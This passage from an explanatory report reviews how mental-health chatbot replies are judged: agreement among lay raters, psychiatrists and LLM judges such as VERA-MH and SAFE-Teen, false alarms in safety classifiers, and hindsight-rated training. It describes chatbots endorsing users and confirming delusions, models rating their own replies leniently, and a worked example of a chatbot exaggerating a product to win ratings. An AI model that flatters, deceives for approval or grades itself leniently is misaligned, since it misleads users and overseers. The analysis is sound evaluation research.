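Lay raters found the friend and therapist personas about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat the two as equivalent if the difference was reliably below half a point, and it was. They conclude that helpfulness ratings reveal little about endorsement. That may well be true, but the test can't show whether lay raters reward endorsement strongly or ignore it, because across the full set of replies the friend endorsed only about 0.31 standard deviations more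 than the therapist. If each extra standard deviation of endorsement raised a reply's helpfulness by half a point, the friend would lead by about 0.15 points, which is compatible with the observed lead of roughly 0.1. The test does show that a developer who compared the personas on helpfulness alone would not have learned that the friend agrees with users more.

### Judging replies to strangers

The 94 lay raters were observers, reading strangers' posts about a boss or boyfriend on an ordinary day. Someone whose boss has just humiliated them will probably welcome agreement more and question it less, although they also know far more about what the boss did. The raters are therefore a poor substitute for a user in distress, and the study provides little evidence about what Ruth could have noticed on the evening she wrote to her sister. The raters are more like the lay people whom companies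 pay to compare replies, who also read about other people's troubles and usually have no clinical training.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between trained and untrained observers of 200 text conversations in which one party described a personal problem and the other offered support. Three communication experts and a pool of online workers answered up to nine questions about each conversation, from a set of 21 drawn from three existing rating schemes and a new one the researchers developed. Median agreement (kappa) was 0.58 among the experts and 0.33 between the workers and the experts. The workers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

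In one conversation, the supporter told someone in difficulty that everybody wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive of the person's feelings, but one of the workers saw it as validation. At least one worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, but no two experts disagreed with each other in this way.

For some of the conversations, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six questions, such as whether the reply made the person feel understood, the workers' ratings matched these people's ratings better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that the workers and the support-seekers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar without any shared insight. Even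 so, the experts' kappa of 0.11 is very low and shows that they were poor judges of how the replies had felt to receive. A developer who wants to know that should ask the user.

Professionals and the public can agree quite well on the general qualities of an answer. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, had 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rate answers to questions from an online counselling forum. Both groups rated the chatbots' answers as clearer, more supportive and more respectful than answers written by therapists. But the researchers had first checked that none of the answers contained harmful content, so the two groups were comparing acceptable answers, which is easier than judging whether an answer is dangerous.

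### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists with between 4 and 13 years of clinical experience agreed with each other less than the experts in the studies above, who were mostly not practising clinicians. The psychiatrists rated replies from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, drinking and ADHD, without knowing which model had written which reply. The table gives each psychiatrist's average score on the eight scales, where 5 is the best score, and the ICC for a single rater.

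| Factor | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
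| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, the usual cutoff for poor reliability, and the two scales that directly concern harm have some of the lowest values. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores improves reliability only somewhat, to ICCs between 0.22 and 0.56. Agreement was similar in another group's study, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), where 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of concerning chatbot behaviour with an ICC of 0.31.

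Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three scores for a reply typically lay from their average. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 have a spread of 0.67 on this measure, and scores of 4, 4 and 5 have a spread of 0.44. The spread was widest for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). It was narrowest for ADHD (0.461). The psychiatrists disagreed on every subject, and moderately more on the most dangerous ones. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but its confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.26, so it could be tiny.

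After the ratings, the researchers interviewed the three psychiatrists, and each gave a coherent account of their scores. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that couldn't, even if they did little good. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to get help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat and not try again. Rater C emphasised culture and circumstances, because advice that suits one community may be wrong for another. Each outlook is respectable, and a patient could meet any of them in a clinic. But the study had only one psychiatrist of each kind, so it can't separate the outlook from the individual. People can also come up with a coherent explanation afterwards for scores they gave partly by feel.

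### Which end of the harm scale is bad

The paper is inconsistent about what a high score means on its two harm scales. According to the methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale. The rubric in the appendix matches this, with a severity score of 5 meaning "no foreseeable harm" and a 1 meaning that death or irreversible harm is likely. In the results, however, Jafari and colleagues treat higher scores as more potential harm. They conclude that Rater C, who gave the highest harm scores and the lowest scores for empathy and boundaries, considered the replies more dangerous and less therapeutic than the other raters did.

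The rubric, in which 5 means the least harm, is almost certainly right. The psychiatrists saw its full wording beside every reply while they rated. If 5 meant the most harm, all three would have judged the typical reply from a leading chatbot to be close to lethal. That includes Rater A, who gave the highest scores overall because most replies were safe enough. The paper's overall averages also make sense only if 5 is good on every scale.

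On this reading, Rater C saw the least harm in the replies but found them the least empathetic and the worst at stating their limits. This undermines the paper's description of a rater who was strict about everything. If a developer turned these scores into harm labels, this psychiatrist would be the most lenient rater on the panel by the two harm scales, but the strictest by the average of all eight scales.

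### The psychiatrist who gave almost every reply a 2

The raters disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states what a chatbot is and when the user needs a professional. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2, while Rater A mostly gave 3s, 4s and 5s. In the interview, Rater C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional, and was surprised that so few replies included one. Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy.

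Jafari and colleagues see this disagreement as a conflict of values that averaging can't resolve, and part of it is. Rater C thinks a chatbot must always say that it is a chatbot, because it can't know how isolated or ill its user is. Rater A thinks a suitable referral makes that clear enough.

But the rubric also made the conflict worse. A score of 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 means that the reply states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. Many replies presumably recommended a doctor without saying "I'm an AI" and without diagnosing anyone. Such a reply fits half of each description, so each psychiatrist had to decide which half counted. If the researchers had asked separately whether each reply contained an AI disclaimer, a recommendation to seek professional help or a diagnosis, the psychiatrists would probably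 have agreed on most of the answers. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but that disagreement would have been visible.

Krippendorff's alpha for this factor is −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret to mean that when one rater scored a reply high, others systematically scored it low. But alpha can also be negative simply because raters use different parts of the scale. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither rater distinguished between replies. The paper also reports that Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where Rater A gave a 4, but Rater C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so Rater A's score made very little difference.

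### OpenAI's clinicians

Companies have to decide what their chatbots should say to people in crisis whether or not psychiatrists agree with each other. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company did this for a version of GPT-5 released that October. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and the desirable and undesirable replies to them. It then asked outside mental health experts to review the guides. They covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For example, when a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people, the desired reply encourages contact with others.

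Over several months, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, advised on the general approach, or rated replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than the older GPT-4o on psychosis, mania and similar problems, 42% fewer on emotional reliance, and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm. These are relative reductions, so 39% could mean a fall from 50% of replies to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%.

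OpenAI's more prominent claim, a reduction of 65% to 80%, is a different measurement. It is the company's estimate of the drop in replies that don't fully comply with the taxonomies in real ChatGPT traffic, compared with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports automated tests on deliberately hard cases, in which language models graded 27% of the August version's replies to mental health cases as acceptable, and 93% of the October version's.

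The clinicians' figures are the smallest of these. The comparisons used different older models, so this doesn't prove that the automated graders were too generous. But OpenAI used the taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its progress, and a model trained to follow them should score especially well when graded against them. Clinicians can also object to problems the taxonomies omit. The clinicians' 39% to 52% is therefore probably the better evidence of improvement, although they belonged to OpenAI's network.

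### Comparing percent agreement with an ICC

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies, which the company calls fair. These percentages aren't comparable with the three psychiatrists' ICCs of 0.09 to 0.30, so the underlying agreement in the two groups could be much the same, even though OpenAI's figures look higher.

Percent agreement includes agreement by chance. OpenAI's clinicians chose between two options, desirable and undesirable. If they considered half of the replies undesirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, and agreement of 71% to 77% would give a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. If they considered only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same percentages would give a kappa between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI doesn't report a kappa or an ICC.

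Agreement also depends on how many options raters have. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists used a five-point scale, and any two of them gave exactly the same score only 32% to 38% of the time. But a 4 from one and a 5 from another would count as agreement if the question were whether the reply was acceptable. The choice of cutoff also affects the result. For one question in Kumar and colleagues' study, a standard measure of how well the crowd matched an expert ranged from 45 to 95 out of 100, depending only on where the researchers split a seven-point scale in two.

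An ICC also depends on how much the replies really differ. If the real differences have a variance of 0.3 and rater error adds a variance of 0.7, the ICC is 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.30. If rater error stays the same but the real differences have a variance of 2.1, the ICC rises to 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75. All three psychiatrists rated most replies as close to harmless, so there was little real variation in harm. OpenAI's clinicians compared a newer model with an older one on conversations chosen to be hard, which probably gave them a wider mix of good and bad replies.

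The kind of ICC that Jafari and colleagues report also counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently stricter than another. This is right if the scores themselves are used as labels, because the difference between a 3 and a 4 then matters. Strictness matters less for a reward model trained on comparisons, since a psychiatrist who marks everything one point lower still prefers the same reply in each pair. Rater C's boundary scores would work poorly for comparisons, because if 92% of replies get a 2, about 85% of randomly chosen pairs are ties at 2, and a reward model can learn very little from ties.

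### Noise, values and predictions

If clinicians disagree because of noise, they share a standard but apply it unevenly, perhaps because they are tired or have read the rubric differently. More training should then bring their ratings closer together, and the average of several ratings should be better than any one of them. If they disagree about values, the average may reflect a standard that none of them holds. Jafari attributes the disagreement to values in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), which reports that the team also polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference and found them almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. The poll makes it less likely that the three original raters were an odd group, but it doesn't rule out noise, because people who are guessing also split evenly.

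The best evidence that disagreement between clinicians is noise is that they can agree well when they have a clear task and enough practice. *ADAPTS* (2026), which concerns software that scores psychiatric symptoms, required clinical raters to reach an ICC of at least 0.8 on a standard interview before collecting data, and had them recheck their scoring every week. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians used a structured rubric to rate how chatbots handled suicide risk and reached a reliability of 0.77. Kumar and colleagues' experts also agreed much better on whether a supporter had asked questions, which anyone can see in the text, than on whether the supporter had communicated understanding. By comparison, a single 90-minute session for eight new scales seems rather short.

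Training doesn't always bring clinicians into agreement. The three clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026) had two calibration sessions about chatbot conversations with adolescents, and still found it hard to agree on the right balance between approaches to safety. Alpha across all three was only 0.55. Jafari and colleagues rightly add that long discussion may produce conformity instead of insight. If a rubric defines harm badly, clinicians who have trained on it until they agree will all make the same mistakes.

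*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, notes that when two annotators outvote a third, the third may have a different threshold or may just have misread the post. A small panel can't settle which, but researchers could learn more by having clinicians rate the same replies again a month later. If Rater C gave the same scores, that rater's strictness would be a stable standard. If a psychiatrist's second scores differed from the first as much as from a colleague's, most of the disagreement would be noise. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how consistent each one's ratings would have been.

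Some of the disagreement may come from different predictions rather than from noise or different values. Rater B thinks a cold, cautious reply drives people away from help, and Rater A is less worried about this, but both may want the same thing for the patient. A trial could test who is right by randomly assigning people with mild problems to a warm reply or a cautious one, then asking a month later whether they had contacted a doctor. Such a trial would be much harder to justify for suicidal users, and suicide is one of the subjects on which the psychiatrists disagreed most. Without data on outcomes, experts can keep making opposite predictions for a long time.

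### What a clinician cannot see in a transcript

Some of what clinicians need to know isn't in the text, so reading more carefully won't help. For example, whether endorsement is harmful depends largely on whether the user is right, and a clinician reading the conversation has only the user's word for that. Colin's belief about the van looks like a delusion, but a woman whose former husband is stalking her might describe the same van, and a chatbot that offered her innocent explanations could put her in danger. A psychiatrist who met either of them would ask questions and might speak to a relative.

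The clinician also doesn't know what the user will do next or who else they can turn to. Rater C said both change the risk. A suggestion to see a therapist may help someone with insurance but discourage someone who has already spent a year on a waiting list. Age matters too, and users don't always state it.

A clinician also cannot see how things turn out. Rater A gave the example of a chatbot that tells someone they are doing fine, which may feel supportive today but delay treatment for years. Several of the harms that worried the psychiatrists similarly came from something the reply left out. Jafari and colleagues' severity scale is based on what could happen if the user follows the reply. This makes such harms easy to miss, because a user who follows a pleasant, empty reply does nothing, and nothing visibly goes wrong.

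Even clinicians who see the patient in person often disagree. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the American psychiatric manual in which the kappa for some diagnoses was as low as 0.20, and a review in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Rater B said there is no objective test for a good response.

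## Validation studies: how well automated classifiers stand in for clinicians

Clinicians can't read all of a popular chatbot's traffic, so researchers write the clinicians' standard as a rubric and have an LLM judge apply it. To check the judge, they have clinicians label some of the same conversations and measure how well the labels match. In the best of these studies, the judge agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with each other. It can then reasonably stand in for that panel, but the agreement is much weaker evidence that it recognises harm.

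### How an LLM judge labels a conversation

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Its developers work at Spring Health, a mental health company. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which one language model plays a user, following a profile that clinicians have checked, and talks to the chatbot under test. A second model, the judge, reads the conversation and answers up to 35 multiple-choice questions about it, most of them yes or no.

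The questions cover five dimensions: whether the chatbot detected possible suicide risk, asked about it clearly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. Within each dimension, the judge checks for the most serious failures first. A "yes" means the chatbot failed in that way, so the judge rates the dimension "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and moves on to the next. The judge rates a dimension "best practice" only if every answer in it is "no". If the user shows no sign of suicide risk, the judge marks the conversation "not relevant" and stops.

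Suppose a user writes that she hasn't slept for weeks and everyone would manage better without her. The chatbot says it is worried about her and gives her the number of a crisis line, but never asks whether she is thinking of suicide. The judge would probably rate the first dimension as best practice, because the chatbot noticed the risk. It would give the worst rating on the second, because the chatbot didn't ask about suicide, and skip the remaining questions. It would then rate the chatbot on human help, where giving the crisis line number counts in its favour.

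This procedure lets a developer see which question produced a bad rating. In earlier versions, the judge received the whole rubric at once and returned ratings that nobody could trace to a reason. Belli and colleagues could have asked it to explain its ratings, but they doubt such explanations are trustworthy. The drawback of the new procedure is that one answer can move a rating from best to worst.

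The test is also deliberately narrow. Colin never mentions suicide, so the judge should mark his conversation "not relevant" even though the chatbot confirmed his delusion.

### VERA-MH's first judge and its replacement

The first automated judge was far more lenient than clinicians. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 15 clinicians supplied 75 ratings of simulated conversations. The judge rated 88% of the chatbots' behaviour as best practice, while the clinicians gave that rating to 46%. The clinicians rated 7% of the behaviour "actively damaging", a rating the judge never used.

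Depending on the dimension, the judge gave the same rating as a clinician in 41% to 60% of cases, while two clinicians gave the same rating as each other in only 36% to 48%. But a judge that always answered "best practice" would have matched the clinicians in 46% of cases. Belli and colleagues attributed the clinicians' disagreement partly to limited training and to rating options that were hard to tell apart, and they revised both the rubric and the judge.

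The main validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, followed in February 2026. Researchers at Spring Health simulated 90 conversations by combining ten user profiles, three models playing the user and three chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation on the five dimensions, producing 450 sets of three ratings. The clinicians were unanimous on 75% of the sets and split two to one on nearly all the rest. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between their majority rating and the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. For three other models tested as judges, it was 0.77 to 0.82.

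The leniency had largely gone, since GPT-4o was milder than the majority as often as it was harsher. The four models still missed some of the most serious failures, matching the majority's rating in only 77% to 85% of the cases where the majority saw a high potential for harm. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst, probably because of the scoring procedure.

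The judge also agreed less with clinicians when the simulated user was at lower risk or disclosed less. These subgroups were small, but weaker agreement there would matter because many real people only hint at suicidal thoughts. It is unclear how well the simulated users hinted, since clinicians' impressions of how openly a user disclosed risk matched the intended level in only 37% of ratings.

The May 2026 version increases the number of user profiles from ten to 100, the maximum number of questions from 30 to 35, and the recommended limit on turns per conversation from 20 to 30. Testing one chatbot costs about $220, roughly the price of an hour or two with a psychiatrist. Belli and colleagues still rely on the February study for evidence that the judge agrees with clinicians. Much of that agreement probably carries over because the procedure is similar, but longer conversations with more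 varied users could be harder to judge.

### Choosing a judge for conversations with teenagers

*SAFE-Teen*, published in November 2026, covers more kinds of harm. Its 22 criteria for conversations with simulated teenagers include responding to indirect signs of suicide risk, not diagnosing mental illness and not encouraging emotional dependence. The judge reads the whole transcript once for each criterion, decides whether the criterion applies and, if it does, rates the chatbot's response as a pass, partial pass or fail.

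To choose an automated judge, the researchers compared Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 30 conversations. Three clinicians from a group of ten rated each conversation before seeing any automated result. They rated 658 pairs of a conversation and a criterion, and at least two of the three agreed on 612. Sonnet matched this majority in 91% of cases (an alpha of 0.63) and GPT-6.1 Sol in 89% (0.52), so the researchers chose Sonnet.

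Most of these matches were easy, because most criteria don't apply to most conversations. If Sonnet and the clinicians both find no medication advice in a conversation about loneliness, for example, that counts as a match. Sonnet and the clinician majority both rated the chatbot's response in only 58 cases, fewer than three per criterion, and the alpha for those cases was 0.66. The researchers then used Sonnet to grade 32,555 conversations and reported failure rates for individual criteria, such as 52% for indirect suicide risk, though some of those rates may be very inaccurate.

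Comparisons between conditions are safer. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9% when the researchers told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and instructed them to put safety first. Even if Sonnet is somewhat too strict or too lenient in both conditions, the direction of the change should be right.

Two features of the test slightly overstate the judge's agreement with clinicians. The researchers chose Sonnet using the same 30 conversations from which they report its agreement. They also excluded the 46 cases that divided the clinicians most, in which all three gave different answers. This was unavoidable, since there was no majority to match.

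The low agreement among the three clinicians (an alpha of 0.55) also makes their majority judgment a less dependable standard. One difficult question was whether a chatbot should ask a teenager about dangers the teenager hasn't mentioned or avoid introducing new worries. Ten clinicians rotated in groups of three, so the "correct" answer could depend on which three reviewed the conversation.

### An audit with 39 scales

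*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used 39 scales, 13 of them about mental health. Its simulated users covered five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. They held 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and Claude models scored the results from 1 to 10 on every scale.

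Clinicians outside the team checked only a small part of this. The 27 doctors described earlier rated how concerning the chatbot's reply was and how realistic the user's message was, but not the more specific scales, such as whether the chatbot encouraged dependence. Their ratings of concern correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with each other's. The doctors may also have had little psychiatric training, since none of the ten who named a specialty named psychiatry.

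The doctors also saw only one message and one reply at a time, so their ratings could not test a central finding of the audit, that concerning behaviour builds up over a conversation. One of the researchers, a psychiatrist, rated 270 whole conversations and agreed well with the judge (ICC 0.73). But this psychiatrist had helped design the audit, so the agreement partly shows that the judge applies the rubric as its designers intended.

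Two models agreed even more closely as judges, with a correlation of 0.91 on an overall measure of risk. The results therefore don't depend much on the choice of model, but both models could be wrong in the same way. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), a study of general medical answers, four LLM judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models judged their own replies 0.9 points less concerning, on average, than other models did. The main audit avoided this bias by never using a model to judge itself. The study found no general leniency towards other models from the same company, which is mildly reassuring about studies that use one Claude model to grade conversations with another.

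### Why judges can agree with clinicians better than clinicians do

| Study | Measure | Clinicians with each other | Judge with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH, 2025 | Same rating | 36–48% | 41–60% |
| VERA-MH, February 2026 | Alpha | 0.77 | 0.81 (majority) |
| SAFE-Teen | Alpha | 0.55 | 0.63 (majority) |
| Audit with 39 scales | Correlation | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The judge scores higher than the clinicians in every row, which might suggest that it does the job better. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built around high-risk mental health conversations, reports a similar result. Its clinicians agreed on 89.4% of comparisons between individual ratings, and its judge matched the standard derived from those ratings at a higher rate.

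An automated judge can agree with the majority of clinicians more often than clinicians agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than they are. Suppose three clinicians share a standard for labelling conversations harmful or harmless, and each applies it correctly 90% of the time, making mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of conversations. The majority of the three will be correct on 97.2%, because one clinician's mistake is usually outvoted. A judge that is also correct 90% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently, will match that majority on 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028, or about 88%, which is 6 points higher than the agreement between two clinicians.

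A fairer comparison treats the judge as one more rater. When the researchers did this in the February study of VERA-MH, alpha was 0.76 instead of 0.77, so the judge behaved much like another clinician on the panel.

The audit's judge has a different advantage, because it was compared with individual doctors. Random errors by both doctors lower the correlation between them, whereas a very consistent judge adds little random error of its own. If the doctors' errors were independent, even a judge that perfectly captured what the doctors had in common would have a correlation of only √0.41, or about 0.64, with a single doctor. The judge's actual correlation of 0.49 is higher than the 0.41 between two doctors but below that maximum.

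### Agreement with a panel and harm to users

These calculations give the same result whether or not the clinicians' shared standard is right. Developers revise the rubric and the judge's instructions until the judge's labels match the panel's, so it applies the panel's standard, including any mistakes in it.

In the February study, all six clinicians worked for Spring Health. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* acknowledges that their shared procedures and approach to managing risk may have inflated their agreement. A panel with different habits might lead to a different classifier. A developer could tune a separate classifier to each of the three psychiatrists with conflicting outlooks and validate each against that psychiatrist's ratings, but the classifiers would often disagree about the same reply.

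A clinician's label can differ from the user's own view, as one real conversation shows. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Several of the researchers work for Ash's maker. They counted a conversation as a failure if the user disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot provided no crisis resources. They found three failures, all involving self-harm. In one, the user left grateful feedback saying that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation.

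The rule may still be a good one, because Ash couldn't have known that this user would calm down, and another user in the same state might have needed the number. But a classifier that reproduced this label perfectly would be detecting missing crisis resources. Its agreement with clinicians can't show whether it also detects people who came to harm.

To find that out, researchers would have to compare classifier labels with what happened to users. For example, they could grade the transcripts from a randomised trial and check whether the conversations with the worst grades predicted worse health or more regret a month later. VERA-MH, SAFE-Teen and the 39-scale audit can't provide this evidence because their users are simulated, so there are no later outcomes to measure.

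### Rare harms and false alarms

Validation studies also use conversations in which problems are unusually common. In the February study of VERA-MH, 24% of the clinicians' ratings were "high potential for harm". Severe cases are far rarer in ordinary traffic, so a classifier with the same error rates would have a much larger share of false alarms among its flags.

Suppose 760 of a million conversations are severe, about the rate the classifier for Claude's traffic found for reality distortion, and a classifier screens them with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which would be very good by the standards of these studies.

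| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 722 | 9,992 | 10,714 |
| Not flagged | 38 | 989,248 | 989,286 |
| Total | 760 | 999,240 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches 722 of the severe conversations but raises about 9,990 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags are right. If 24% of the conversations were severe, as in a test set with many problem conversations, 97% of its flags would be right. Its specificity would have to be about 99.93% for half of its flags to be right in the million conversations. A study of 30 or 90 conversations is too small to distinguish 99.93% from 99%.

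In a study by Stamatis and colleagues, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash without seeing the LLM judge's labels, and found 6 that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge flagged all 6, along with 5 of the other 594 (a specificity of 99.2%), so 6 of its 11 flags were right. That share was so high because such conversations made up 1% of the sample, about 13 times the rate in the invented example. At the invented example's rate of 760 cases in a million, a judge with the same accuracy would be right in about 8% of its flags. Six cases are also too few to establish the judge's sensitivity, which could plausibly be as low as 54%.

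OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in its own monitoring and compares it to testing for a rare disease. It estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, fewer than 1% of the flags from the classifier in the example would be correct.

False alarms matter less when a person checks them. Clinicians who read only the 10,714 flagged conversations would find 95% of the severe ones while reading about 1% of the traffic. Stamatis and colleagues accepted false alarms from their judge because clinicians would review the flags. They also ran the judge four times on each conversation and, in the later half of the audit, counted a flag only if it appeared at least three times. Repetition removes random errors, but probably not systematic ones, such as a phrase the judge consistently misclassifies.

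A developer who used the flags directly as training labels would have a much bigger problem, because more than nine in ten of the examples marked severe would be false alarms. The chatbot could learn to avoid whatever the false alarms had in common, such as frank talk about sadness.

### What a single transcript hides

VERA-MH evaluates each conversation separately. This keeps the test simple, but real users return for more conversations. Someone might write on Monday that they want to hurt a former manager, and on Thursday ask what time an office building closes. Nothing in Thursday's conversation alone would lead a clinician or classifier to flag it.

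People also develop private ways of talking. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who told Ash about a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, suicidal thoughts and levels of risk. When the user later used only the symbols, Ash's safety classifier did not flag them. A chatbot can also look better when earlier and later conversations are considered. The user whose urge to self-harm went away had received crisis resources from Ash seven days before the conversation that was counted as a failure, and again three days after it.

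OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to use such context. A model writes *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The system currently covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It would probably not cover someone like Colin, whose false belief grows a little in each conversation, unless he threatened to harm himself or his neighbours.

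In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, the rate of safe replies rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so how many unsafe replies remain is unclear. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could do more damage than an error in one label because it can affect how ChatGPT responds to the user in later conversations.

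OpenAI also tested whether the summaries made everyday chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This is good evidence that the summaries don't spoil ordinary conversations. But a reward model trained on those preferences would score the two kinds of reply about equally, even though one is safer when a user is in danger. Users at risk might have a preference, quite possibly for the less safe reply. Someone who asks an innocent-sounding question and gets a cautious answer because of what they wrote last week may feel watched and tap the thumbs-down.

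## What models learn when trained on immediate or hindsight ratings

Developers could train chatbots on users' retrospective ratings instead of their immediate reactions. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this without waiting for real outcomes. Their method, *hindsight simulation*, shows evaluators a simulated outcome of the user's decision before asking for a rating. They compared chatbots trained on these ratings with chatbots trained on immediate ones.

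### Foresight value and hindsight value

A user who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how well it will work. Liang and colleagues call the benefit the user expects at the end of a conversation the conversation's *foresight value*. Its *hindsight value* is the average benefit when the outcomes come from a model of the world that isn't given the chatbot's words. Those words affect the hindsight value only by influencing what the user decides to do.

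Good advice raises both values, but making the user too optimistic raises only the foresight value. If a chatbot claims that a laptop has a feature it lacks, the user expects more from the laptop, but the simulated laptop still lacks the feature. The researchers propose leaving the conversation out of the simulating model's input. That model may still make mistakes about laptops, but the chatbot can't cause them by misleading the user.

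In the shopping experiments, a visit to a shop scores 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys something that lacks a feature they need. If the customer buys a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid. For example, a customer who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scores 0.8.

Suppose a shopper is considering a $500 laptop that has a 30% chance of running the software she needs. The shop also has a suitable laptop for $400, but its listing is so vague that neither she nor the chatbot considers it. The chatbot exaggerates the $500 laptop's chances, so she buys it, 90% sure that it will run the software.

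Foresight value = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62

True value = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.46

An honest chatbot would have told her that the chance was 30%, and she would have left without a laptop, for a score of 0. Exaggerating scores 0.62 higher than honesty if she rates the chatbot at the till, but 0.46 lower on average if she rates it after trying to install the software.

If these values were scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, evaluators who went by foresight would prefer the exaggeration in 65% of comparisons. Evaluators who saw an outcome first would prefer it in 69% of comparisons when the laptop happened to be suitable and 27% when it wasn't, or about 40% overall. They would still favor some exaggerations that turned out well by luck, as Baron and Hershey's work on outcome bias would predict, but they would prefer the honest reply in most comparisons. A simulator can also draw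 many outcomes for the same reply, whereas Ruth's sister can have only one first reaction to the message.

Average results are less reassuring when harm is rare and severe, because a comparison records which reply the evaluator preferred but not by how much. Even if evaluators always pick the reply with the better outcome, a kind of reply that slightly helps nine users and severely harms the tenth will win nine comparisons out of ten.

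### What the theorem proves

The formal result in *RLHS* is narrower than the argument about misleading users. It concerns how far into the future evaluators need to see. It assumes that the benefit at each step lies between a fixed minimum and maximum, and that each later step counts for less by a constant factor γ, which is below 1. Evaluators are also "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that they choose the better future more often the larger its lead, along the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. If they see N steps after the conversation, the lead they perceive differs from the true one by at most

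γ^(N+1) × (maximum − minimum) / (1 − γ)

With benefits between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 18 when N is 0, which guarantees almost nothing because two futures can differ by at most 20. When N is 50, the limit is about 0.09, and evaluators will choose almost as if they had seen the whole future.

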